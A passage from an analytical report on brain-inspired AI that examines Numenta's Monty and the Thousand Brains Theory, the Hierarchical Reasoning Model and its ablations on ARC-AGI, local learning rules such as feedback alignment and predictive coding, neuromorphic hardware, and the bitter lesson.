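RCN does better than HTM on the four tests. Its sideways connections and feedback have a basis in the visual cortex, though the cortex may use them differently. The model works, and on captchas it needed less data than a conventional network and handled changes in spacing better, but it was not more accurate. It has not passed the fourth test. Vicarious moved into robots for warehouses and factories, and in 2022 Intrinsic, an Alphabet robotics company, bought it. George and the rest of the research division joined DeepMind.

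## Monty: recognizing objects by moving a sensor over them

Monty is a program that recognizes an object by moving a small sensor over it, much as a person can identify a mug in the dark with one fingertip. It is the first working system based on Jeff Hawkins's later theory of the neocortex, which he developed at Numenta and now pursues at a nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project. Monty learns where an object's features are relative to one another, whereas Numenta's earlier algorithm learned what tends to come next in a sequence. Monty uses the sensor's movement to connect each observation to the last.

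### The Thousand Brains Theory

Monty is named after Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist who found that the neurons in a small vertical column of cortex respond to the same patch of the body. Mountcastle later suggested that the human neocortex grew large by repeatedly copying this unit, and that every copy runs the same basic algorithm. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, two of the project's leaders describe this idea as "absolutely true".

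In the standard account of vision, each area passes its results up to the next, and only the higher areas represent whole objects. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) argue in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* that every cortical column can learn whole objects by itself. A column receives input from one small patch of skin or retina, together with information about how that patch is moving. From these it builds a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object, and stores the object's features by location. The theory assigns each part of the job to a layer of the column:

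- Cells in layer 6 track where the patch is on the object and how it is oriented, using codes like those of grid cells and head-direction cells. Movement updates both by path integration.
- Cells in layer 4 pair each sensed feature with its location.
- Cells in layer 3 combine many such pairs into a stable representation of the object.
- The thalamus, through which nearly all sensory signals reach the cortex, rotates the incoming signals to match the object's orientation.

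Thousands of columns, for touch as well as vision, would then each have their own model of the same object, which explains the theory's name. They would vote on what the object is through the long connections between them. Connections up the hierarchy would instead let an area use an object that the area below recognizes, such as a wheel, as a feature of a larger object, such as a car.

Some of the anatomy fits the theory. As far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement. The second visual area (V2) receives some input directly from the thalamus, not only through V1, and the first areas for vision and hearing are connected in both directions, so the cortex is not a simple chain. But these facts don't show that a column in V1 has a model of a whole object, and Hawkins and colleagues concede that the standard hierarchical view "has significant support".

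Neuroscientists disagree about the starting point, the cortical column. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that columns may have no function, partly because some squirrel monkeys have a well-known kind of column in V1 and others lack it, with no obvious difference in their vision. Experimenters have reported grid-like firing in a few places outside the entorhinal cortex, but nobody has shown that each column has cells that track a sensor's location on an object.

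The theory is also vague about what the early areas represent. When a reader raised this in a forum discussion of the Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert*, a team member replied that they "don't know exactly" what the whole objects in V1 would be, only that they should be much more complex than an edge. They also guessed that a single column might learn 10 to 100 objects. The reader also objected that most sideways connections are short, which suggests that a column communicates with a few dozen neighbours rather than the whole cortex. The team answered that columns can vote without all having learned the same objects, as long as there is some overlap. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. On the first test, the theory combines some well-supported facts about movement and wiring with a central claim that is still a conjecture.

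### How Monty tells a spoon from a fork

Monty uses software modules rather than simulated neurons. Each learning module, its equivalent of a column, stores models of objects and compares them with what a sensor detects. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its first tests. The sensor captures a close-up patch of 64 by 64 pixels, with colour and depth. From this patch, it outputs the central point's colour and location in space, the orientation of the surface there, and how strongly the surface curves.

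To learn an object, the program moves the sensor over the surface and stores each report at the matching location in the object's reference frame. A teacher supplies the object's name and rotation. The finished model is a cloud of points, each with an orientation and a colour. Leadholm and colleagues call this method the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, because it links a feature to whichever location is active at the same moment.

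Recognition is a search through hypotheses. Each hypothesis $k$ consists of an object, a rotation $R_k$, a location $x_k$ on that object and an evidence score $e_k$. The search has four steps:

1. The program treats every stored point on every known object as a possible starting location. For each one, it works out which rotation of the object would make the stored surface orientation match the sensed one.
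2. When the sensor moves by $v$, the program moves the location in every hypothesis too, after turning the movement into that object's reference frame.
3. It compares the new observation with the points stored near the new location, and raises or lowers the evidence.
4. It stops when one hypothesis leads the others by a fixed margin. After 500 steps without a clear winner, it gives its best guess.

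The second and third steps amount to

$$x_k\leftarrow x_k+R_k^{-1}v,\qquad e_k\leftarrow e_k+\Delta e_k^{\text{shape}}+\Delta e_k^{\text{other}}$$

The shape term compares surface orientations and can be positive or negative. The other term, for features such as colour, can't be negative, so a red banana gains less evidence than a yellow one but doesn't lose any for being red.

Suppose the sensor lands on the handle of a spoon that is standing upright. The program has models of a spoon and a fork of the same length, with locations measured in centimetres from the end of the handle. The handle's curvature shows that it is vertical, but not which end is up. The sensor then moves up 4 cm and is still on a handle. Four of the many hypotheses would change as follows:

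| Hypothesis | Location before | Location after | What the model has there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon, bowl at the top | 8 | 12 | Handle | Rises |
| Spoon, bowl at the bottom | 8 | 4 | Handle | Rises |
| Spoon, bowl at the bottom | 3 | −1 | Nothing | Falls |
| Fork, prongs at the top | 8 | 12 | Handle | Rises |

More movement along the handle would eliminate further locations, but it could not separate the spoon from the fork if their handles are alike. Monty can choose a better movement. It takes the leading hypotheses for the two most likely objects, lines up their models in the same space, and looks for the point on the first object that is furthest from anything on the second:

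$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\min_j\;\|x_i^{\text{spoon}}-x_j^{\text{fork}}\|$$

Each point on the spoon's handle is close to a point on the fork's handle. The largest gap between the two objects is at the head, so Monty moves the sensor there. In Leadholm and colleagues' example, the evidence quickly shifted to the spoon after this one movement. Monty can use the same calculation to distinguish between two possible rotations of a mug, by moving the sensor to where the handle should be.

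Using a stored model to plan movements is elegant, but it contributed little to the overall results. When the sensor already followed ridges and edges along the surface, adding planned movements raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Planned movements might matter more for objects that are harder to tell apart. They were also easy to carry out in the simulator, where the sensor could jump straight to its target, whereas a robot would have to move an arm there without hitting anything.

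A system with several sensors can recognize an object in fewer movements if its modules vote. One module might have the hypothesis that its sensor is on the rim of a mug. It uses the second sensor's position relative to the first to calculate where on the mug the second sensor should be, and sends this location as its vote. The second module adds evidence to its own hypotheses near that location. Two sensors that both detect parts of a mug therefore support each other only if the parts are in the right places relative to each other.

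Adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps without much effect on accuracy. But the system always stopped once two modules had reached a conclusion, regardless of how many were running. The second-fastest of eight modules will usually finish sooner than the slower of two, even if they never communicate. Measuring the contribution of voting would require running the same number of modules with voting switched off.

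### Tests on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on simulated versions of the 77 objects in the YCB set, which includes mugs, tools, cutlery and food packages. Monty learned each object in 14 rotations, one for each face and corner of a cube.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned rotations, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
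| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, with noise, every object bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty clearly passes the second test, and the result for blue objects is impressive because many of the 77 have similar shapes. It copes with new rotations because it calculates the rotation from what it senses instead of choosing from a list of rotations it has seen. If several rotations of one object stay equally likely for five steps in a row, Monty reports that it can't distinguish them, which is correct for a symmetrical object such as a plain bowl. The rotation errors in the table use whichever of these rotations is closest to the true one. That is fair only if the object is symmetrical, and Leadholm and colleagues checked that the rotated models nearly coincided.

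They also found that the evidence scores grouped ten of the objects by shape, with cutlery, boxes and cups in separate clusters. They contrast this with deep networks, which tend to rely on texture. But Monty's designers built in this preference for shape when they decided that a wrong colour could never count against a hypothesis.

The noise was milder than it might appear. It moved each sensed location by about 2 mm, and Monty calculates its movement as the difference between one sensed location and the next. When these differences are added up, everything between the first and last locations cancels:

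$$x_{k,t}=x_{k,0}+R_k^{-1}(x_t-x_0)$$

The error in a hypothesis therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps, the way it would for an animal or robot that has to estimate its own movements. In *Help with space and poses*, a discussion on the project's forum, the team confirms that the simulator supplies very precise 3D positions, but notes that most experiments add noise to them.

The objects also appeared one at a time, with nothing in front of or behind them. Monty had to recognize the same 77 objects it had learned, not new examples of the same kinds. These experiments therefore don't show whether Monty can do what a person who has learned what a mug is can do, which is recognize one with a different shape.

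### The comparison with vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. They took one transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled photographs and trained it further on the 77 objects. Another started from random weights. Each transformer received whole images with colour and depth, showing the objects in the same rotations that Monty learned. To keep the comparison fair, they didn't let Monty's sensor move around the object, and they tuned the transformers extensively.

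After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them in new rotations, while the transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%. Random guessing would identify 1.3%. After eight views, Monty identified 88%. Its average rotation error was still 46 degrees, far above the medians in the earlier tests, so some estimates must have been badly wrong. The pretrained transformer learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at judging their rotation.

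This is a real advantage when data are scarce, but the transformer trained from scratch is a weak baseline because it starts with little built-in knowledge about images. Engineers with only a few images per object would normally generate more by turning, shifting and recolouring them. Leadholm and colleagues left this out so that both systems would have the same data. However, Monty's designers had already built in what the transformer would have learned from such images, namely that an object stays the same when it turns and that its colour matters less than its shape.

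The largest claimed advantage is in training computation. Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the pretrained transformer. For the transformer trained from scratch, the paper prints the factor as "34,0000", which must mean about 34,000, given how much training each network had. Pretraining used 14 million images 90 times each, or 1.26 billion presentations, while training from scratch used 1,078 images 75 times each, or about 81,000. The networks were the same size, so pretraining took about 15,600 times as much computation. Dividing 528 million by 15,600 gives about 34,000.

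Nearly all of the larger factor comes from pretraining, which a developer does once and which serves many other tasks. Someone who downloads the pretrained network only has to do the extra training on the 77 objects. By the same arithmetic, that still takes about 11,000 times as much computation as Monty. Storing a point takes hardly any calculation, whereas backpropagation has to adjust 86 million weights again and again.

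Monty leaves much of its computation until recognition, when it has to test hypotheses about every object it has learned. With 77 objects, it was still more accurate than the transformers for the same amount of computation. But the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects, while a transformer's hardly changes. Monty stored about 4 million numbers for the 77 objects. If it learned 21,000 objects, to match the number of categories in the transformer's original training, it would have to store about 1.1 billion numbers at that rate, and recognition would take about 270 times as much computation.

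Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the growing demand for resources and expect to reduce it by merging similar models and reusing parts that objects share. On the forum, a team member suggested giving each module a fixed capacity that degrades gradually, and said the team was "not worried too much about it at the moment". These remedies are plausible, but merging models would let new learning disturb old knowledge, and one of Monty's main attractions is that it avoids this.

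### Does Monty solve catastrophic forgetting?

In the continual-learning test, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, without retraining on earlier ones. After each new object, they had to identify all those learned so far. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as similar objects accumulated. The pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects almost as soon as it learned new ones.

The transformer had almost no protection against forgetting earlier objects. Leadholm and colleagues stopped training on each object once accuracy on it reached 90%, which limits forgetting, but they used neither replay nor a method such as elastic weight consolidation. Each stage contained only one object, so the easiest way for the network to reduce its error was to give that object's name to everything. The researchers considered a common remedy, ignoring the outputs for earlier objects during training,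 but rejected it because a network with only one possible answer has nothing to learn.

They defend the test as realistic because an animal usually doesn't find different kinds of fruit side by side. That is a good reason to want a system that learns one thing at a time, but it doesn't justify leaving out the methods engineers would use. Saving even one image of each object for replay would probably have helped a lot, as it did in earlier experiments. An even simpler method is to keep the pretrained network fixed and assign each image to the nearest prototype, as prototypical networks do, so that learning a new object doesn't change anything already stored.

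Monty avoids forgetting for the same reason. Each object has its own reference frame, and during training a teacher tells Monty which one to use, so new points can't overwrite another object's. Leadholm and colleagues anticipate the objection that Monty simply adds memory. They reply that it stores far fewer numbers than the transformer has weights, and that an earlier model of theirs resisted forgetting with a fixed capacity. But keeping objects separate matters more than the total size. It has the same drawback as in Vector-HaSH, since Monty's models of two similar mugs share nothing.

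### Brain theory or geometry?

The third test is hard to apply here because Monty has both a design based on cortical columns and explicit three-dimensional geometry, and the transformers had neither. The program stores points in ordinary 3D coordinates, uses rotation matrices, and finds nearby points with a k-d tree, a standard data structure that developers discuss in the forum thread *Possibility of Faster Recognition with Monty*. It contains no grid cells, although they are central to the theory.

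Monty's algorithm most closely resembles the particle filter, which robots have long used to find their position on a map. The robot keeps many guesses about where it is. Whenever it moves, it updates each guess to reflect the movement, then gives more weight to the guesses that match what its sensors detect. Monty does nearly the same thing, with an object in place of the map and a sensor, such as a fingertip, in place of the robot. Björn Browatzki and colleagues had already used a particle filter in 2014 to let a humanoid robot recognize an object by turning it in its hand.

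Leadholm and colleagues discuss this work and how Monty differs from it. The humanoid robot compared large images of the object from different directions, whereas Monty locates a small patch on the surface in three dimensions. Monty also estimates the object's rotation, detects symmetry and can combine several sensors by voting. The Thousand Brains Theory makes the broader claim that the cortex represents everything in reference frames, including abstract ideas such as those of mathematics. The experiments with household objects provide no evidence for that claim.

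Another related method comes from industrial vision. In 2010, Bertram Drost and colleagues published a way to describe an object by pairs of surface points and their orientations. Pairs in a new scene vote for the object's position and orientation. The method needs only a 3D model of the object, with no training by backpropagation and no theory of the brain. A method like this would be a much better comparison for Monty than a transformer, because it also uses explicit geometry. If Monty did better, its movement, small patches or voting might be the reason; otherwise, explicit geometry probably explains Monty's results.

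The comparison also left out specialist systems for estimating an object's position and rotation. On the BOP leaderboard for YCB-V, which uses real images of cluttered scenes containing some of the same objects, the best system for objects seen in training scored 0.938 out of 1. NVIDIA's FoundationPose led a second BOP ranking, for objects not seen in training, with 0.882. These scores can't be compared directly with Monty's, because the systems receive accurate 3D models and have a different task. But they show that deep networks can judge rotation well when designed for it, so the adapted transformer's poor result is weak evidence about deep learning in general.

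The project's public claims have been bolder than its paper. Its forum announcement said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" with no catastrophic forgetting, while the paper says that its main purpose is not to show that Monty, in its current form, is superior to all other learning systems. The paper's more cautious position is closer to the evidence. Monty beats a poorly matched conventional network on little data, but nobody has yet shown that this is due to anything specific to cortical columns.

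Monty's brain-inspired methods for combining local observations and choosing the next movement could still be useful, regardless of their origin, when a sensor covers only a small area at a time. This is the case for a robot that explores by touch or a doctor's ultrasound probe. For most machines, sensing only a small patch is a handicap, because a depth camera usually captures the whole visible surface at once.

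### Objects with parts, and parts that move

The 2025 tests used rigid objects, with a single model for each. In the theory, the hierarchy is meant to handle combinations of objects, such as a mug with a logo. The system should learn the logo once and then store it as a feature at a location on the mug. It could then recognize the same logo on a hat, without a new model for every combination. In the forum discussion *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (2025), the team explains that a lower level might first learn a stapler as one coarse object, while other levels learn it in different detail.

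The team has been slow to produce measured results for such objects. In October 2025, it was still working out how to measure success, as the topics of *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* show. In *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), a January meeting, the team debated whether to write a paper or spend the time on development. The Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reports improved models of composite objects, a finished prototype of a two-dimensional sensor module and a working connection to MuJoCo, a physics simulator, but it gives no accuracy figures.

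To handle moving parts, *Object Behaviors* proposes giving each module a second reference frame that stores changes instead of fixed features. For a stapler, the first frame would contain its shape, and the second would record that the top swings up, with the timing of each stage. Both frames would use the same information about the sensor's movement, but each would have its own position and orientation. The system could then learn how a hinge moves on a stapler and recognize the same movement on a box it has never seen open. According to the document, the project has implemented only the part for static objects.

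Monty is therefore far from passing the fourth test. The project has started to consider much larger systems. *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026) estimates that a system on the scale of the human neocortex would need 200,000 learning modules, and examines which hardware could run them. Each module would have its own models and its own input, so the computation would differ greatly from the large, uniform matrix multiplications that today's AI chips are built for.

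## Why these proposals have had little practical success

Monty is only a few years old, but Soar's chunking dates from 1986 and sparse distributed memory from 1988, and neither is a standard part of AI systems today. People have explained this in several ways that lead to different expectations. Better chips should help if unsuitable hardware is to blame, but not if the brain-like part of a system was never what made it work.

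### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The clearest recent case of misplaced credit began in June 2025, when *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network, HRM, that solved hard puzzles with only 27 million weights. Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. HRM copies three features of the cortex: cortical areas form a hierarchy, the higher areas work more slowly, and signals travel back as well as forward.

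HRM consists of two small transformers. A fast module works on the details of the puzzle $x$, while a slow module, meant for planning, stays fixed. After $T$ fast steps, the slow module updates once:

$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\ \ (T\text{ times}),\qquad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L)\ \ (\text{once})$$

Here $z_L$ and $z_H$ are the states of the fast and slow modules. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle quickly, after which further steps change little. In HRM, each slow update changes the state that the fast module settles toward, so the computation can go on for longer. The model computes its answer from the slow state. It can repeat the whole procedure for up to 16 rounds, starting each round from the states reached in the previous one. During training, it is corrected after every round.

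Wang and colleagues also shortened the training by tracing the error back through only the last step of each module, whereas full backpropagation would trace it through every step. A theorem justifies this shortcut if the states have stopped changing. They considered it more biologically plausible because the network doesn't need a record of its earlier activity.

HRM's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both far larger models. It also solved difficult Sudoku puzzles and mazes on which the language models scored zero. Its near-perfect Sudoku scores came from training on 3.8 million puzzles, although the paper's abstract mentions nearly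 perfect results together with 1,000 training examples. When trained on 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55%.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. If activity varies equally in ten directions, the result is 10, and if nearly all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1. After training, the slow module scored 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of about 3. The corresponding ratio between high and low areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. In an untrained HRM, the two modules scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

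### What the ablations showed

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then replaced its parts one at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms that the model is impressive for its size. HRM solved 32% of the hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 but only 2% of those from the harder ARC-AGI-2.

HRM's two-level design contributed little to its score. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

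The repeated rounds mattered much more. Using two rounds instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and using eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

ARC Prize also found that HRM depended on training with the example pairs from the test puzzles. The answers to those puzzles stayed hidden, so this wasn't cheating. But when HRM answers, its input includes a learned label for the puzzle instead of the examples, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. The language models were given the examples as input and had to work out each rule from them. The scores of 40.3% and 34.5% therefore came from systems doing rather different tasks.

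*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) went further and rebuilt HRM without its biological justification. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network with two layers. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, improves the notes several times, and then uses them to improve the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's "slow" state was simply the current answer. If so, the similarity to the mouse cortex may arise only because the answers to 100 different Sudoku puzzles vary in many ways.

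With at most 7 million weights, TRM raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 40% to 45%, on ARC-AGI-2 from 5% to 8%, and on mazes from 75% to 85%. The largest gain was on Sudoku, where Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one part at a time:

| Model | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| TRM with attention layers | 74.7% |
| TRM with fewer steps per round | 73.7% |
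| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The shortcut meant to be closer to the brain reduced performance the most. Tracing the error through a full cycle of steps, as ordinary backpropagation does, added about 31 points. Splitting the network in two also lowered performance.

HRM's repeated rounds can fairly be called brain-like too, since feedback connections were one of the three features Wang and colleagues wanted to copy, but the idea was already available in AI. The Universal Transformer of 2018 ran the same layers repeatedly and learned when to stop. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that recurrent transformers without HRM's design also steadily reduce their errors over 16 steps, while a plain transformer does not improve.

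According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), voting among 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle accounts for 10.75 points of TRM's ARC-AGI-1 score, and TRM solves nothing when given the wrong puzzle label. ARC Prize gave TRM its first prize for papers in 2025, but small recursive models have not kept up on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an online book, reports ARC-AGI-2 scores of 70–80% for leading language models and single digits for HRM and TRM.

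Independent researchers switched off Numenta's dendrite network and its sequence memory and found that both contributed little, much as happened with HRM. Replay, however, did contribute when the Atari agent was tested in the same way. Discussions of HRM on X drew more than 4 million views, and the ablation that changed how HRM was interpreted came from outsiders.

### Does local learning scale?

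Many proposals also give up backpropagation, and this loss may outweigh the benefit of the mechanism they add. The simplest way to find how each weight affects the error is to change the weights slightly, one at a time, and see whether the error falls. A network with a million weights would then need about a million runs for a single round of corrections, while backpropagation computes all the corrections with about as much computation as three runs.

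Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) sympathize with brain-inspired AI, but they argue in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that purely local self-organization can't account for how well brains learn. They think the brain probably somehow approximates what backpropagation does. If they are right, a machine that uses only a simple Hebbian rule resembles the brain less than its designers suppose.

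Sergey Bartunov, Adam Santoro and colleagues tested several more plausible approximations in 2018. One was feedback alignment, which removes an awkward requirement of backpropagation. To compute the blame for a unit deep in the network, backpropagation sends errors backwards through exactly the same weights that carried the signals forwards. Neurons have no obvious way to do that. Feedback alignment uses fixed random weights $b_{jk}$ instead:

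$$\delta_j=\text{slope}_j\times\sum_k b_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

Random feedback can train a network because the forward weights gradually adapt until the feedback points in a useful direction. Another method, target propagation, gives each layer a target for its activity instead of an error.

On handwritten digits, these methods came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories of photographs, they collapsed. Backpropagation named about 29% of the images correctly, feedback alignment about 7%, and the versions of target propagation less than 2%. (Even backpropagation's score was low because the team avoided the shared weights of convolutional networks, which brains don't have either.)

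This result no longer settles the question. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues used a local rule to train the feedback weights to mirror the forward ones, and nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. However, their method still sends an error backwards through every layer. It makes backpropagation more plausible as a theory of the brain, but engineers who already have backpropagation have little reason to switch.

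Predictive coding, in which each level learns from its own prediction error, has also improved, but its main difficulty is training deep networks. At the start of each training example, the only error is at the output, and each step passes part of it down one layer. If a tenth gets through at every step, the layer ten levels below the output at first receives only one ten-billionth of the error. Running more steps lets the signal build up but slows training.

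Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found in a 2024 benchmark that predictive coding matched backpropagation in small convolutional networks but fell behind in deeper ones, although extra layers normally help. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti, El Mehdi Achour and Christopher Buckley trained predictive coding networks with more than 100 layers by changing how the network scales its signals. This was real progress on depth, but they tested the networks on simple tasks such as classifying digits and small pictures of clothing. Language modeling is far harder than these tasks, and the leading models still learn by backpropagation.

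The best argument for local rules may be that they would suit hardware unlike today's computers. Backpropagation has to store the activity of every layer until the error comes back, then coordinate changes across the network. A chip that stores each weight next to the circuit that uses it could apply a local rule without moving all that information. Local rules may therefore have had little success partly because they are a poor match for today's computers.

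### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. An idea wins the lottery if it happens to suit the computers and software available at the time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were well known by 1990, but deep learning became dominant only after researchers began to run it on graphics processors, which were designed for video games and happen to be very good at multiplying large, dense matrices.

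Most brain-inspired designs need different hardware because their activity is sparse and irregular, and their units often have separate memories. One speech network, for example, ran 112 times faster on a specially configured chip but only about three times faster on an ordinary processor.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some of the brain's physical organization, are meant to solve this problem. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester explains two of the main principles. Neurons respond only when they receive a pulse, so a neuromorphic machine can put a processor to sleep when no pulses arrive. Brains also have no separate memory to fetch data from, so the machine keeps information close to where it uses it.

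Some of these machines are large. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, simulates 1.15 billion neurons using at most 2,600 watts. In 2025, a research team adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2 chip and estimated that it would run up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small graphics processor, with half the energy. But the model is tiny by current standards. In October 2026, Rhodes still described designing algorithms that work within the hardware's constraints as part of the research. Apart from some low-power sensors, neuromorphic computing has not found a large market.

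The energy argument for such chips has also become more complicated. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that brains and language models use per word. A brain uses about 20 watts, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which comes to 6 joules per word. Language models on modern graphics processors use less. The comparison is rough, since the brain also handles vision, balance and keeping the body alive while a person speaks, but it undermines the claim that brains are more efficient at everything.

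The models reach this efficiency by serving many users at once. Moving the weights out of memory takes a fixed amount of energy $k$, which the users share, while the computation for each user takes a further amount $m$. With $b$ users, the energy per word is

$$E(b)=m+\frac{k}{b}$$

If $k$ were 10 joules and $m$ were 0.1, serving a single user would take 10.1 joules per word, but serving 100 users together would take 0.2 joules per word for each. A robot or a hearing aid has only one user, so it can't share the 10 joules among many. Brains work efficiently without this sharing, and by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate they store 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the largest single AI processor in a survey of 170.

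The brain's clearest remaining advantage is in learning. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the whole human body uses roughly 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years, about as much energy as training a language model with 10 billion weights. *NeuroAI and Beyond* estimates 50 gigawatt-hours for a frontier model, over 2,000 times as much.

Unsuitable hardware is a good explanation for why sparse and local methods are slow, and it probably discouraged people from trying them at scale, but it doesn't explain why some of them are inaccurate. HTM predicted taxi demand less accurately than a conventional network on ordinary computers, and a different chip would not have changed its predictions. Better hardware may not favour brain-like algorithms either. IBM's NorthPole chip, announced in 2023, keeps memory beside its processors as the brain does, but it was running an ordinary deep network when it recognized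 images with about 25 times the energy efficiency of a comparable graphics processor.

### General methods and more computation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offered a broader explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods overtake these programs by using more computation as it becomes cheaper. Researchers spent years trying to encode what good chess and Go players know, but the winning programs relied on massive search and, in Go, on learning from self-play. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar path.

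Several of the systems in this report have built-in assumptions about their tasks. The vector system for Raven's puzzles started with a list of attributes and rules, the recursive cortical network with knowledge about outlines, and Monty with three-dimensional geometry. All three needed less data than a conventional network on tasks that suited their assumptions. No one has shown that any of them would gain a much wider range of abilities from a thousand times more data and computation.

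But Sutton argues against building in knowledge, and much of what neuroscience might offer is methods of learning. Replay, for example, builds in no knowledge of Atari games. A learning rule that the brain uses for vision, language and movement would be the kind of general method Sutton recommends, if it made good use of more computation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also objected in 2019 that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, such as in the design of convolutional networks. In a 2025 interview, Sutton himself criticized language models for learning from what people wrote instead of from their own experience.

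The bitter lesson counts against some of these proposals much more than others. It generalizes from a few decades when computation was rapidly getting cheaper. It applies less to problems where experience is scarce, because extra computation can't always replace experience.

### How little the brain data settle

Even if the brain contains a better learning algorithm, researchers still have to find it, and the evidence usually fits many candidates. The theory in *On Intelligence* led to two very different versions of HTM, to the recursive cortical network and, eventually, to Monty. These programs have little in common because the theory left nearly every engineering decision open.

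More data may not be enough to narrow the choice. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, while it ran three early video games. They knew every connection on the chip and could record everything it did. When they removed one transistor at a time, they found some that only one game needed. These were parts of simple circuits that the other games happened not to depend on, but a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that the ones needed only by Donkey Kong did something specific to that game. The analysis revealed real patterns but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

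According to The Transmitter, the engineers behind ChatGPT know all of its connections and weights, but this hasn't given anyone a deep understanding of how it works. Rhodes, who would like to copy the brain, says it isn't easy to use as a blueprint because so much about it is still unknown.

Marblestone and colleagues suggest identifying what each part of the brain is trained to do, which is easier to specify than the full circuit. They propose that evolution supplied many different training signals that change as an animal grows up. For example, an infant might first detect faces with a crude innate rule, such as two dots above a line, and then use those detections to train a better system. Such signals could partly explain how the brain learns from so little data, even if its learning rule is close to backpropagation. The failures of particular codes or circuits are weak evidence against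 this idea, which has been tested much less than grid cells or sparse codes.

### Ideas that deep learning has already absorbed

The record also looks worse than it is because brain-inspired ideas that succeed stop counting as alternatives. Convolutional networks and replay, for example, are now standard parts of deep learning. Critics who look only at the remaining proposals therefore miss these successes.

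Neuroscience's influence on AI is hard to measure. The Transmitter lists regularization and dropout among the principles that neuroscience inspired, and links dropout to the unreliability of real synapses. But the 2014 paper that presented dropout in full compared it with sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and favours genes that work in many combinations. Penalizing large weights, a common form of regularization, has a long history in statistics. A resemblance noticed afterwards, like the one between attention and associative memory, doesn't show that neuroscience influenced AI. The influence is clearer in reinforcement learning, which grew partly out of research on how animals learn from reward.

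*Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), by the neuroscientist Renato Duarte in The Transmitter, examines citations between the two fields. Duarte finds that the connection is real and growing, but also "narrow and tool-heavy". Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

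Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Two replies listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page argue that Duarte's method may miss ideas that people carried from one field to the other, and that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising. Both points could be true. Some people did move between the fields, as Hassabis and Hinton did, and they may not have cited what they learned as students. But a growing number of papers doesn't show that the methods in them work, and AI research as a whole has grown very fast.

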